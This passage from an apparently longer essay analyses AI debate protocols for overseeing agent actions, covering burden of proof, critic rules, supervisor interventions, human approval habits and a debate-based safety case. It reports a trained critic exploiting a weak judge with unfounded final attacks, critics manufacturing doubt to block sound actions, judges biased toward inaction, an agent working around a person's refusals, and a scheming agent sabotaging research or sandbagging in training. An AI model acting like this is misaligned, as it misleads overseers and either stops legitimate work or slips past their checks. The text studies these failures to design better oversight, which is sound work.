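A judge's bias toward the last speech it reads is a separate problem from a debater's ability to make arguments that the other side has no chance to answer. Showing the judge the speeches in different orders can address the bias, but it doesn't give the proposer a chance to reply.

### What the remedies would stop

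Wells and colleagues suggest having both debaters write their final statements at the same time. The critic could then no longer tailor its last attack to the proposer's rebuttal, but this wouldn't stop the back-stab, because the proposer would still have to write its rebuttal before seeing that attack. Elasky points out that under this format the proposer, like the critic, could save arguments for its last statement.

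**Swapped sides.** Policy teams switch sides from round to round, and the forum author suggests rerunning AI debates with the models swapped. This helps if one model is more persuasive than the other, because the judge can hear each model argue for each answer. It doesn't help if the advantage comes from the role. If the critic wins 90% of debates regardless of the merits, two models that take turns as critic will each win half of their debates, but the verdicts will be as bad as before. If the debaters are copies of one model, swapping them changes nothing. Swapping sides also makes a model argue for answers it thinks are wrong, which the 2018 game was designed to avoid.

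A fixed points bonus for the proposer, meant to offset the critic's advantage, would have had no effect in the training runs by Wells and colleagues. They subtracted the proposer's average reward from the reward for each of its eight attempts, so a bonus given to every attempt would cancel out. The designer would instead have to lower the score the judge requires for approval. This would allow some correct solutions to pass that would otherwise be rejected, but also some wrong ones that the critic had rightly exposed. A proposer that expected the lower threshold might also put less effort into its case.

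**Penalties for refuted objections.** Wells and colleagues also suggest a large penalty for the critic when the proposer shows that an objection is spurious. This goes directly to the reason the critic attacked correct solutions. Let $G$ be the critic's gain if its objection succeeds, $L$ its loss if the judge finds the objection spurious, and $p$ the chance of success. Compared with saying nothing, objecting pays only when

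$$p > \frac{L}{G+L}.$$

If the penalty is four times the gain, the critic should object only when it is more than 80% confident of succeeding. It would then not report a 60% chance that the storage is live, even though the approver would want to know about it. The critic's silence would also become weaker evidence that a request is sound. One solution is to let the critic state the probability of a flaw and penalise it only for overstating that probability, much as prover-estimator debate does with the estimator's probabilities.

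Another weakness of the penalty is that somebody has to decide which objections are spurious. If the same weak judge decides, the proposer now has a reason to denounce good objections in the harsh language that worked for the critic. The proposer also needs a turn after the critic's last objection, and so gets the last word.

**Extending the debate.** Elasky recalls an idea from the 2020 work by Barnes and Christiano, in which either debater can give up some of its reward to add another round. If both want to continue, a random draw decides which one gives up the reward. Suppose a win is worth 1 and another round requires giving up 0.05. A proposer falsely accused in the last turn will accept that loss if it expects a reply to raise its chance of winning from 30% to 80%. This makes the back-stab much less attractive, because the critic can't be sure that any turn is the last.

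The critic could respond by forcing the proposer to incur the fee repeatedly. Six false objections, each needing its own round, would take 0.30 from the proposer. If the fee went to the opponent to keep the game zero-sum, the critic would even gain from deliberately false objections. It could also make small misleading claims that each lowered the proposer's chances by less than the fee, so the proposer would lose more by answering them than by ignoring them. A reply also helps only if the judge can follow it, and the Llama judge might have favored the harsher speaker however many rounds it read.

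Elasky also suggests requiring each debater to present its full case in its first speech. Any later argument would have to respond directly to something new, and the designer would instruct or train the judge to enforce this. A critic that began by calling a solution correct could no longer attack it at the end.

The critic's best response would be to put every imaginable objection into its first speech, which brings back the problem of spreading. Also, if the critic discovers in its last turn that the storage belongs to the live system, a judge who follows the rule has to disregard this and may approve the deletion. A tournament can accept such a result to keep the contest fair, but the approver would do better to hear the late objection and give the agent another turn to answer it.

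Barring late arguments would not stop the critic from condemning every solution from the start, and a penalty for false objections would do little about an attack that nobody can answer. A designer would probably need both measures, or similar ones. Wells and colleagues say it is unclear whether such patches can produce a robust protocol or whether subtler failures would keep appearing.

### Should AI debate borrow policy debate's rules?

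*Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a May 2026 post, argues that policy debate has spent decades dealing with people who try to game its rules, so its solutions are worth testing. Its author is most interested in the separation between constructives and rebuttals, and in cross-examination, which gives an opponent time to expose deception or a bad citation. The post also suggests that different models could specialise in different speeches. It doesn't recommend policy debate's verdicts, and in the comments its author calls the plans that teams propose ridiculous.

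The post describes the critic as saving its most valuable criticism for the final turn, but in the transcripts that Wells and colleagues describe, the late attacks were mostly unfounded. A rule against late arguments helps the judge immediately if it excludes worthless points. If the critic is saving its best point, the rule helps only if training teaches the critic to make that point earlier.

David Africa, a former parliamentary debater who has run experiments on AI debate, replied that human debate is more useful as a guide to what goes wrong. Human debaters pick up whatever judges reward, such as speaking very fast or misusing phrases like "structural reasons". Africa finds that AI debaters, by contrast, are often too eager to agree at first. Training them to be aggressive might fix that, but the aggression could carry over into other behaviour, or they could learn to exploit the judge.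 The critic in the training runs is a fair example of a debater exploiting the judge.

Africa's main objection is that extra roles and rules could weaken the benefits of self-play. Much of AI debate's appeal comes from having copies of one model compete under enormous training pressure, and the resulting debates may look nothing like human ones. Extra roles and rules could also make the game harder to analyse, so Africa thinks each one needs a strong justification.

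Self-play can work with unequal roles, and Wells and colleagues used it with a proposer and a critic, but unequal roles remove a useful check. When two copies of a model play a symmetric game, each should win about half the time, and a lopsided result shows that the format favours one position. Nobody knows in advance how often a critic should win, so a 70% win rate could mean that the critic is exploiting the judge or that the proposals are bad. Prover-estimator debate has unequal roles and comes with proofs, but its designers chose the roles to make the proofs possible, and nobody has proved anything similar about policy debate's format of eight speeches and four cross-examinations.

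Elasky largely agreed with Africa but added, crediting Barnes, that if debaters have to present their whole case at the start, debate can in theory settle only problems in the complexity class MA. These are roughly the problems a judge can settle with quick, partly random checks of one complete proof. In the 2018 theory, debate could settle all problems in PSPACE, which researchers believe is a far larger class. Barnes also thought that people might at first use debates with complete opening cases in practice, so this limit may not matter for a while.

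The two sides are closer than they first appear. Elasky said further study of human formats was not very useful, but in the same comment suggested a rule against late arguments that is almost the same as policy debate's. Africa's objection is persuasive against copying the whole format, but much weaker against trying one rule at a time in a game that already has a proposer and a critic.

The forum author replied to Africa that researchers should measure a policy-style protocol alongside a simpler one. This wouldn't be expensive. Wells and colleagues paid about $250 for a run of 100 training steps, so testing the original four-turn format and six remedies with three seeds each would cost a little over $5,000, or somewhat more if the remedies made the debates longer. Researchers would need to track both how often the proposer finds correct solutions and how often the judge rejects them, because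 the proposer's accuracy kept rising while the critic was misleading the judge.

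## Allocating the obligation when the question is an action

Approving an action differs from accepting an answer because the action takes effect before anyone learns whether the verdict was right. Agents also take many actions in a row, and each can depend on the result of the last, so Irving and colleagues would hold a separate debate for each action.

Debating every action could require many debates. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested AI supervisors on simulated office work in which failed runs averaged 66 steps. A run reached an irreversible step, such as a refund or an email to a customer, about 17 times on average. Debating only those steps would save most of the effort, but if each debate wrongly blocked 1% of sound actions, a run with 17 debates would still have about a 16% chance of blocking at least one. Each debate also takes time, during which the situation may get worse.

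### A deletion, a patch and a forced choice

In policy debate the status quo wins ties. This works well for an irreversible deletion, because later evidence can't undo a wrong approval, whereas after a wrong refusal the company pays for some useless storage and the agent can ask again the next day with better evidence. The earlier example set the loss from a wrong deletion at 9 and the loss from a wrong refusal at 1, which gave an approval threshold of 0.9. If a refusal only means waiting a day for the provider's ownership record, its loss might be 0.05, which raises the threshold above 0.99.

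Whether a deletion can be undone depends on what backups exist, as the recovery of PocketOS's data showed. An agent could therefore argue for a deletion by proving that a working backup exists somewhere the agent can't reach. That may be much easier than proving that nobody needs the data.

Suppose, by contrast, that attackers are exploiting a flaw in a company's web server. An agent asks to install an urgent security patch, and the critic says the patch may break the payment page. Using invented numbers, say each unpatched hour carries a 2% chance of a break-in with a loss of 100 units, and the patch carries a 10% chance of an outage with a loss of 5. Patching now has an expected loss of 0.5, while waiting an hour has an expected loss of 2. The status quo is the more dangerous option, as it was for the cracked dam, so an undecided judge should approve the patch.

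The numbers also limit how long the debate should last. Even a debate that settled whether the patch would break the page could save at most 0.5 units, which fifteen minutes of delay would use up. A sensible rule would be to approve the patch after a few minutes unless the critic had shown a serious problem. The agent should first have to prove the urgency, for instance with a public warning about the flaw, because otherwise any agent could escape its burden of proof by calling its request urgent.

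Some systems reject proposed actions by default, even when something is already going wrong. *OperAItor* (2026) describes AI agents that propose corrective commands for a chemical plant with a fault. In one version, a second call to the same model judges each proposal. If it accepts none within the permitted number of attempts, the system applies no new action. A judge call that fails for technical reasons also counts as a rejection. The plant's ordinary controls may contain the fault for a while, but a rejection leaves it in place.

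In the third case, doing nothing is worse than either proposed action. A data centre loses power, and the battery can keep only one of two servers running long enough to save its data. If nobody chooses, both servers lose their data. Two models each argue for saving a different server. Neither is defending the status quo, so they should have equal burdens of proof, and the judge should pick whichever server seems more important to save. If the judge can't tell, it's better to pick one at random than to continue the debate and risk losing the data on both.

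A designer can also name a fallback in advance. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) proposes a rule for choosing among an agent's candidate actions in which ties go to a conservative baseline. The baseline may be "do nothing" or the action that does least harm on some known measure. For the data centre, it could be saving the server whose records have no other copy. The rule's guarantee about the long-run rate of harm assumes that the agent becomes safe once it is conservative enough. That assumption fails if the baseline is to leave a server unpatched during an attack.

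The tie should go to the option that would do the least damage if it turned out to be wrong. Of these three cases, the deletion is the only one where that option is the status quo.

### What the critic must prove for its own alternative

The critic in the database case could propose detaching the storage for thirty days instead of deleting it, much as a negative team offers a counterplan, and wouldn't have to defend leaving everything alone. It would then no longer need to prove that the storage is live, but it would need to show that detaching would solve the problem the agent was working on and that someone could reattach the storage quickly if a service failed.

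The agent could reply with a permutation that detaches the storage now and deletes it after thirty days if nothing has broken. The critic's proposal would then no longer be a reason never to delete, but the agent would have conceded that it shouldn't delete anything today. If the judge can't choose between two actions, the one that is easier to undo seems the better default. This is close to Brydon's idea of favouring the smaller change, but it compares actions by reversibility instead of size.

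The alternative is also an action, and it can do harm. Detaching a live disk would take the service down until someone noticed. So the critic needs some burden of proof too, and Ali (2026), in *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, measured what happens without one. Two small language models reviewed proposed decisions, each a choice among seven options. The correct choice was the best overall option within a fixed limit, such as a budget. Under one rule, the reviewer's recommendation always took effect, while under the other it did so only if the reviewer correctly showed that the proposal broke the limit and that the recommended replacement didn't.

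The table shows how requiring proof changed the share of final decisions that were the best available, in percentage points.

| Tasks | Reviewer | Proposal was already best | Proposal broke the limit | Proposal was allowed but not best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing policies | Qwen3-8B | +88.5 | 0.0 | −2.1 |
| Choosing policies | Mistral Small 24B | +88.5 | 0.0 | −6.3 |
| Choosing public projects | Qwen3-8B | +59.4 | −2.1 | −51.0 |
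| Choosing public projects | Mistral Small 24B | +40.6 | 0.0 | −87.5 |

The proof requirement reduced the number of already correct policy proposals that each reviewer spoiled from 85 of 96 to none. This follows from the rule, since nobody can validly prove that a correct proposal breaks the limit. But the requirement also stopped reviewers from improving proposals that were merely mediocre, which was a serious drawback for public projects. Among project proposals that respected the limit, requiring proof did more good than harm only if more than 46% (Qwen) or 68% (Mistral) were already the best available.

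Ali also tried telling the reviewers that they could keep the proposal, replace it or pass the question on. Qwen then kept all 48 correct proposals, but also kept 19 of the 48 that broke the limit. Mistral replaced all 48 correct ones. Neither model passed a question on. A designer therefore can't rely on a critic to hold back just because the instructions allow it to.

These experiments used small models and well-defined tasks in which software could check the proof. Still, they suggest that a critic's burden of proof should depend on the alternative it proposes. A critic that proposes a short, reversible pause could need only a specific reason for concern. A critic that proposes a different action, equally hard to undo, should have to meet the same burden as the agent.

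### One thousand proposed actions

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, 900 sound and 100 harmful, and a debate about each ends in one of three ways. All the numbers are invented.

| | Clearly justified | Unsettled | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 sound actions | 700 | 180 | 20 |
| 100 harmful actions | 10 | 60 | 30 |

If the proposer has the burden of proof, only the clearly justified actions go ahead, which are 700 sound and 10 harmful ones. If the critic has it, the unsettled actions go ahead too, for a total of 880 sound and 70 harmful. Moving the burden from the critic to the proposer therefore stops 60 harmful actions and blocks 180 sound ones. This is worthwhile if a harmful action does more than three times as much damage as blocking a sound one.

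This agrees with the threshold formula, since a cost ratio of three to one gives a threshold of 75%, and 75% of the 240 unsettled actions are sound. Among all the actions debated, 90% are sound. An unsettled debate is evidence against a proposal here because debates about harmful actions end unsettled three times as often as debates about sound ones.

Now suppose a harmful action causes a loss of 9 units and blocking a sound action causes a loss of 1. The total loss is 290 under the proposer's burden and 650 under the critic's burden. A third option is to send the 240 unsettled cases to a person, with each review adding 0.5 units of loss. If the person is always right, the total falls to 230. If the person gets one case in ten wrong, it rises to 302, slightly worse than the 290 from refusing all 240.

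Next, suppose the critic learns to raise doubts the judge can't resolve, as the critic trained by Wells and colleagues learned to attack correct solutions. The critic in this example turns 400 of the 700 clearly justified actions into unsettled ones and doesn't change the status of the harmful actions.

| What happens to unsettled actions | Total loss before | Total loss after |
|---|---|---|
| All refused (proposer has the burden) | 290 | 690 |
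| All approved (critic has the burden) | 650 | 650 |
| A person decides, always correctly | 230 | 430 |
| A person decides, with one error in ten | 302 | 542 |

About 91% of the 640 actions now unsettled are sound, so the better of the two burdens has changed, and approving them all is slightly better than refusing them all. The break-even ratio of the harm from approving an unsound action to the harm from refusing a sound one has risen from 3 to almost 10. An approver who kept the old rule would block two-thirds of the sound actions and might take the refusals as evidence that the system was careful.

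Someone has to check the refused proposals to notice the change. An engineer who investigated a random 100 unsettled cases would find about 75 sound ones before the change and 91 after it, a difference too large to be mostly luck. Shifting the burden of proof to the critic would also remove the reward for raising unresolvable doubts, since the critic would then have to refute a proposal to stop it.

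A designer doesn't have to use one rule for all 1,000 actions. Suppose half are easy to reverse, so that a harmful one causes a loss of 1, and half are permanent, so that a harmful one causes a loss of 17, which keeps the average at 9. With the original critic, the total loss falls to 230 if the critic has the burden for reversible actions and the proposer has it for permanent ones. This is as good as sending every unsettled case to a person who never makes mistakes, without using anyone's time.

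### Stepping in before an irreversible action

The supervisors that Canale and Soulis tested worked much like a critic that can offer an alternative. Each supervisor monitored an agent handling refunds, orders and stock for a simulated online shop. Before every irreversible action, it either let the action proceed or replaced it with another, but it could replace only one action per run. It had no information about whether the run would succeed. After an intervention, the researchers restored the simulation to that moment and let the agent continue five times from the replacement action. They compared the success rate with that of five continuations from the agent's original action.

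| Supervisor | Intervened in runs heading for failure | Average gain in success in those runs (points) | Intervened in runs heading for success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 of 62 | 45.5 | 2 of 25 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 of 62 | 43.5 | 3 of 25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 of 62 | 35.5 | 1 of 25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 of 62 | 32.9 | 8 of 25 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 of 62 | 30.6 | 3 of 25 |

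The supervisors intervened in almost every failing run, but their interventions often didn't help. This was clearest with GPT-6.1 Sol, whose corrections raised success by 30.6 points when it watched live and by 45.2 points when it was shown a complete run and told that the run had failed. In the live test, it tended to step in early and make the agent read a document or an order, but the agent could still make the same mistake later.

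Needless interventions did almost no damage, because the supervisor changed one action and the agent then finished the task. A refusal that ended the task would have done more damage. Canale and Soulis deducted 5 points for every interruption to account for the nuisance, and the ranking stayed the same when they deducted nothing or 20 points.

However, the supervisors look better here than they would if fewer runs were failing, since 71% were heading for failure. If only 100 runs in 1,000 were, a supervisor with GPT-6 Luna's rate of false alarms would interrupt about 288 good runs to catch those 100. With Claude Haiku's rate, it would interrupt about 36. Both rates are rough because they come from only 25 runs. The agents were also making honest mistakes, and they could not argue back. An agent that could defend its action might have prevented some false alarms, or talked the supervisor out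 of some good interventions.

### People who approve too readily

Sending unsettled cases to a person works only if the person looks at them. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about the permission requests they get from AI agents. Of the 107 who answered the permission questions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that reading everything would defeat the purpose, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

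They also cite a report from Anthropic that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of permission prompts. This doesn't by itself show that users are careless, because most prompts may be harmless. But a person who approved the 240 unsettled actions in the earlier example at the same rate would approve 223 of them. Only 180 are sound, so at least 43 harmful actions would get through, even if the person refused only harmful ones. The total loss would be more than twice the loss from refusing all 240.

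People seem to apply something like a presumption against dangerous actions. In the survey, 77% said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely. 69% were less likely to permit file deletion, and 23% said they would never allow it. Interviewees also cared whether they could undo an action. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission prompts show whether and how recovery is possible. These findings are self-reported, and people may be less careful in practice.

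A refusal doesn't always end the matter, either. One interviewee turned down several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and carried on another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the earlier refusals. In policy debate, a judge who votes against a plan ends the matter for that round, but an agent can come back with a slightly different plan. If each debate has a 10% chance of wrongly approving a harmful action and the agent gets three independent tries, the chance that at least one is approved is about 27%.

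A refused agent may well find a better method, so banning second attempts would be too strict. One solution is to carry the burden of rejoinder from one debate to the next. If the approver refused a deletion because nobody had checked who owned the storage, whoever later requests an action that would make the same data unavailable should first have to answer that objection.

### Whether AI judges lean towards doing nothing

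If an AI judge already prefers inaction, giving the proposer a heavy burden of proof counts the same caution twice. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) measured this preference with 218 moral dilemmas, each written in two versions. In one dilemma, a driver has hit and badly injured a deer. In the first version, a friend will put the deer down if the driver says to. In the second, the friend is about to put it down unless the driver says stop. A model that thinks the deer should die should speak up in the first version and stay silent in the second. A model that stays silent in both is choosing inaction regardless of what happens to the deer.

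The eight models did this in 6% to 55% of the dilemmas. In all three model families tested at two sizes, the larger model did it less often. Llama 3.1's rate was 49% with 8 billion parameters and 11% with 70 billion. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate, 6%, and more often did the opposite, choosing to intervene in both versions of 23% of the dilemmas.

Lee and colleagues selected dilemmas on which moral theories disagree, and these produce more of the bias. Across the eight models, the bias averaged about 30% on the selected dilemmas and 17% on a random sample from the full pool. Most of the models are also well behind current ones.

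In one experiment, the average preference for inaction rose when a model answered, argued for the opposite in one sentence and then answered again. It fell when the model stated a general principle before answering. In a debate, a critic's objections might similarly push a judge towards refusing the action, whatever their merits, but a model arguing briefly with itself is only weak evidence of that.

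Judges that screen agents' actions don't show a general lean towards blocking. *AgentTrust* (2026) reports tests of an AI judge backing up a set of fixed security rules. On 630 actions, the combination wrongly flagged 2.1% of harmless ones and missed 0.9% of harmful ones, and it never did more than warn about a legitimate action. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines the opposite problem, in which AI judges overlook many of the defects in agents that handle customers' transactions.

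The direction of the bias therefore seems to depend on the model and the task, so a designer would have to measure it for each judge. The designer could use the deer method, asking a judge whether to start a deletion and, separately, whether to cancel the same deletion once it is scheduled. If the judge says no to both, the designer should correct that bias before deciding which side has the burden of proof.

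### The developer's burden

A debate about one deletion decides whether that deletion goes ahead. Somebody also has to show that the whole arrangement of agent, critic and judge is safe enough to use, and that burden falls on the developer. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline how a developer might meet it. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. In theirs, an AI agent does research for an AI company inside an isolated data centre, which the company resets after each job. The danger is that the agent sabotages the research. The developer has to defend four claims:

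1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as it can be played.
2. An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers, or takes wrong actions, in no more than a small fraction of cases.
3. That fraction will stay small while the agent is in use, because debates about its work continue to train it.
4. The agent can't cause an unacceptable outcome with so few errors.

The developer is like an affirmative team that must win every stock issue, but must also raise the other side's objections itself. Buhl and colleagues expect the safety case to include "defeaters", possible facts that would undermine a piece of evidence, and to explain why each isn't a problem.

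They concede that nobody could meet this burden with 2025 techniques. The first claim requires evidence that the agent didn't avoid good strategies during training to keep from learning them, and they don't know how to get that evidence robustly. A judge in a single debate might overlook this gap if the critic didn't mention it. But the critic's silence would be a poor reason to deploy a system, so the burden of rejoinder shouldn't help the developer here.

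The fourth claim depends on what the agent can do. Buhl and colleagues limit their argument to settings where serious harm takes many bad actions. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, each with an independent 1% chance of being bad. The chance of serious harm is less than one in a million if it requires ten bad actions, but 63% if it requires only one. A scheming agent might also coordinate its errors, which is one reason to reset the data centre between jobs.

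The third claim also fails when a single action can be disastrous, because retraining the agent afterwards doesn't undo the action. Buhl and colleagues suggest that developers might instead apply similar methods to candidate actions before the agent carries any of them out. This is closer to what the approver in the database case does, but Buhl and colleagues expect it to solve only part of the problem.

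In the thousand-action example, ten harmful actions got through even with the burden of proof on the proposer. The agent clearly won all ten debates, so a different default verdict wouldn't have stopped those actions. The developer would have to show that the company could survive any ten harmful actions the agent could take. If the agent could delete the only copy of the company's customer records, the developer would first have to make that deletion recoverable or prevent the agent from doing it.
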